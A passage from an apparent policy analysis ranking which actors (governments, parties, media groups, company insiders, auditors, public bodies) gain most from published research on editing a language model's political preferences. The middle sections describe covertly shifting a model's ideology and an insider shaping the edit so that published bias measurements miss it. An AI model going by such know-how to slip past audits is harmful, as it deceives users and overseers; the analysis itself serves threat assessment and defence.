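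Freedom House reports that a Chinese company exported the technology behind China's national internet filter to other governments, including Myanmar's. If governments also buy censored AI from companies, published methods mainly help the sellers, who probably knew them already.

A government that buys a chatbot may have to share control of it with the seller. The Atlantic Council points out that Russia's law doesn't settle whether a foreign government would get a copy of the model or only access to a service in Russia, or who would manage the updates and content filters. A government that wants a chatbot to serve its own interests rather than Moscow's has a reason to adapt an open-weight model at home, and published methods would be more useful to it than to a government content to buy.

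### Parties and media groups

Most political parties have neither much technical expertise nor a large audience for a chatbot. A party can hire a programmer to retrain an open-weight model, but few undecided voters will choose its official chatbot for everyday tasks. Even if they did, an openly partisan chatbot wouldn't be ideological capture.

Parties also have easier ways to reach people. Before Ghana's presidential election in December 2024, automated accounts on several social networks posted messages written with ChatGPT to promote the ruling party, as OpenAI disclosed and Freedom House reports. Whoever ran the accounts did not need to own or retrain a model, and could reach people already using the social networks.

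Suppose the party in the invented example could spend $10,000 to run a network of such accounts and gain influence worth $70,000. Its net gain would be $60,000, compared with $50,000 from capturing a chatbot after publication. If it had the staff for only one of these, it would run the accounts, and the paper would make no difference.

Media groups stand to gain more. A broadcaster or newspaper company with a popular app can add an assistant that answers questions about the news, and readers may trust it to be neutral. The company's owner has authority and an audience, and can rent the computing, but may employ nobody who has trained a language model. Published methods could supply much of that missing expertise, though the company would need them only if a system prompt didn't change the assistant's answers precisely enough.

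This placement is based only on reasoning. Freedom House mostly studies governments and influence campaigns, so its reports don't show how many parties or media groups have their own models.

### People inside AI companies

A company's engineers may be able to change its models without their managers' permission. xAI blamed an unauthorised edit for Grok's remarks about South Africa, and if that explanation was true, it suggests that this can happen. An insider has expertise and uses the employer's computing and audience, but lacks authority and so depends on nobody noticing.

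A published method that works the first time could be valuable even to an expert inside a large AI company, who may have the skill to develop one but can't openly spend months on research or ask colleagues for advice. The insider could easily hide the computing among the company's ordinary experiments.

Getting the edited model into use would be much harder. Other people would probably compare it with the previous version before release, and they could use published measurements to look for a political shift. An insider who knew those measurements could try to keep the shift from showing up in them. It is unclear whether the insider or the people checking the model would gain more from publication, and no insider is known to have used utility control.

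### Auditors and public bodies

Independent auditors are the most likely to gain from the published measurements, because many of them could use the measurements but few could have invented them. They have less need for the editing methods.

They most lack access to the training data and internals of commercial models. The European Union's AI Act already requires companies to disclose training methods and data to the authorities, but this does not help journalists, or users in a country whose government has captured the model. Ball and Hackemann therefore call for shared tests that work without the company's cooperation, in addition to disclosure. Existing tests of political bias mostly cover a single country, a few topics or the left-right spectrum, and would miss a model that is moderate on taxes but favours authoritarian rule.

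Shevlane and Dafoe say that researchers should ask whether defenders, as well as attackers, would have made the discovery themselves. Their example of a defender is Facebook, which employs many AI researchers and might well have discovered a new kind of attack without help. In ideological capture, a large company may be the attacker and a newspaper the defender, so publication makes more difference to defenders than in the Facebook example.

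Some public bodies want to shape a model openly and for good reasons. Ukraine's government may be one. It is developing a national language model with the telecommunications company Kyivstar, as a basis for assistants in public services and business. *Be part of the history of Ukrainian artificial intelligence* (January 2026), from the Ministry of Digital Transformation, invited businesses, schools and cultural institutions to contribute Ukrainian-language texts. A body like this has authority and can easily reach users, but it needs data and perhaps expertise.

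A government also needs a target that the public will accept, and utility control might help most with this. Mazeika and colleagues simulated their citizens' assembly, but a government could convene a real one. Their experiment used 76,476 votes, which would take 100 people just over two hours each at ten seconds a vote. Ten seconds is too short to deliberate, so the members might do better to discuss a few hundred questions properly and use a fitted utility model to predict the rest. The government could then publish the votes and let anyone check how well the model matched them.

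No public body is known to have edited a model's preferences to match the votes of a citizens' assembly. If one did, its successor could keep the name and the software but replace the assembly with party members. The published votes would be the main protection, because outsiders could notice if the model stopped matching them.

### A tentative ranking

The table ranks actors by how much published research on preference editing, including its measurement methods, adds to what they could do without it.

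| Actor | Scarcest resource | Likely gain | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Independent auditors | Access to models, expertise | Large, mostly from measurement | Evidence that people outside AI companies use the measurements |
| Public bodies seeking a legitimate target | Expertise, an agreed target | Moderate to large | Reasoning |
| Smaller states adapting open-weight models | Expertise, sometimes audience | Moderate, less if they buy a model | Evidence of demand, reasoning about use |
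| Media groups with popular apps | Expertise | Moderate, less if prompting is enough | Reasoning |
| Company insiders | Authority | Small to moderate | Reasoning |
| States that command developers | Advanced chips | Small, more if a method adds secrecy | Evidence of authority and audience, reasoning about gain |
| Leading AI companies | None of the four, though perhaps precision | Small, more if a method adds precision | Evidence from Grok, reasoning about gain |
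| Parties without a popular product | Audience | Very small | Evidence of cheaper routes, reasoning about gain |

Auditors' place at the top is fairly secure, because the known uses of *Utility Engineering* are for measurement. The order of the next few rows could easily be wrong. A ranking by harm would look different, since a small gain for a company with hundreds of millions of users could do more harm than a large gain for a provincial broadcaster.

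Data on what developers used would improve the ranking more than further argument. Technical reports on national models could list the papers their developers followed, and former employees could describe what the developers tried and abandoned. Contracts would show whether smaller states buy alignment from companies such as Sberbank or do the work themselves. Download counts for the published code would help less, because downloads from a ministry and a university can look the same.

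Researchers could also compare a government's released adaptation of an open-weight model with the original, using both paired choices and ordinary essays. A large political shift in the choices with little change in the essays would suggest training on lettered questions, as in utility control, while a shift in both could come from several methods. If researchers found the first pattern in several national models released after February 2025, smaller states would probably belong at or near the top of the table. They would belong lower, close to the states and companies that had little to learn from the paper, if developers' records showed only ordinary SFT and system prompts.
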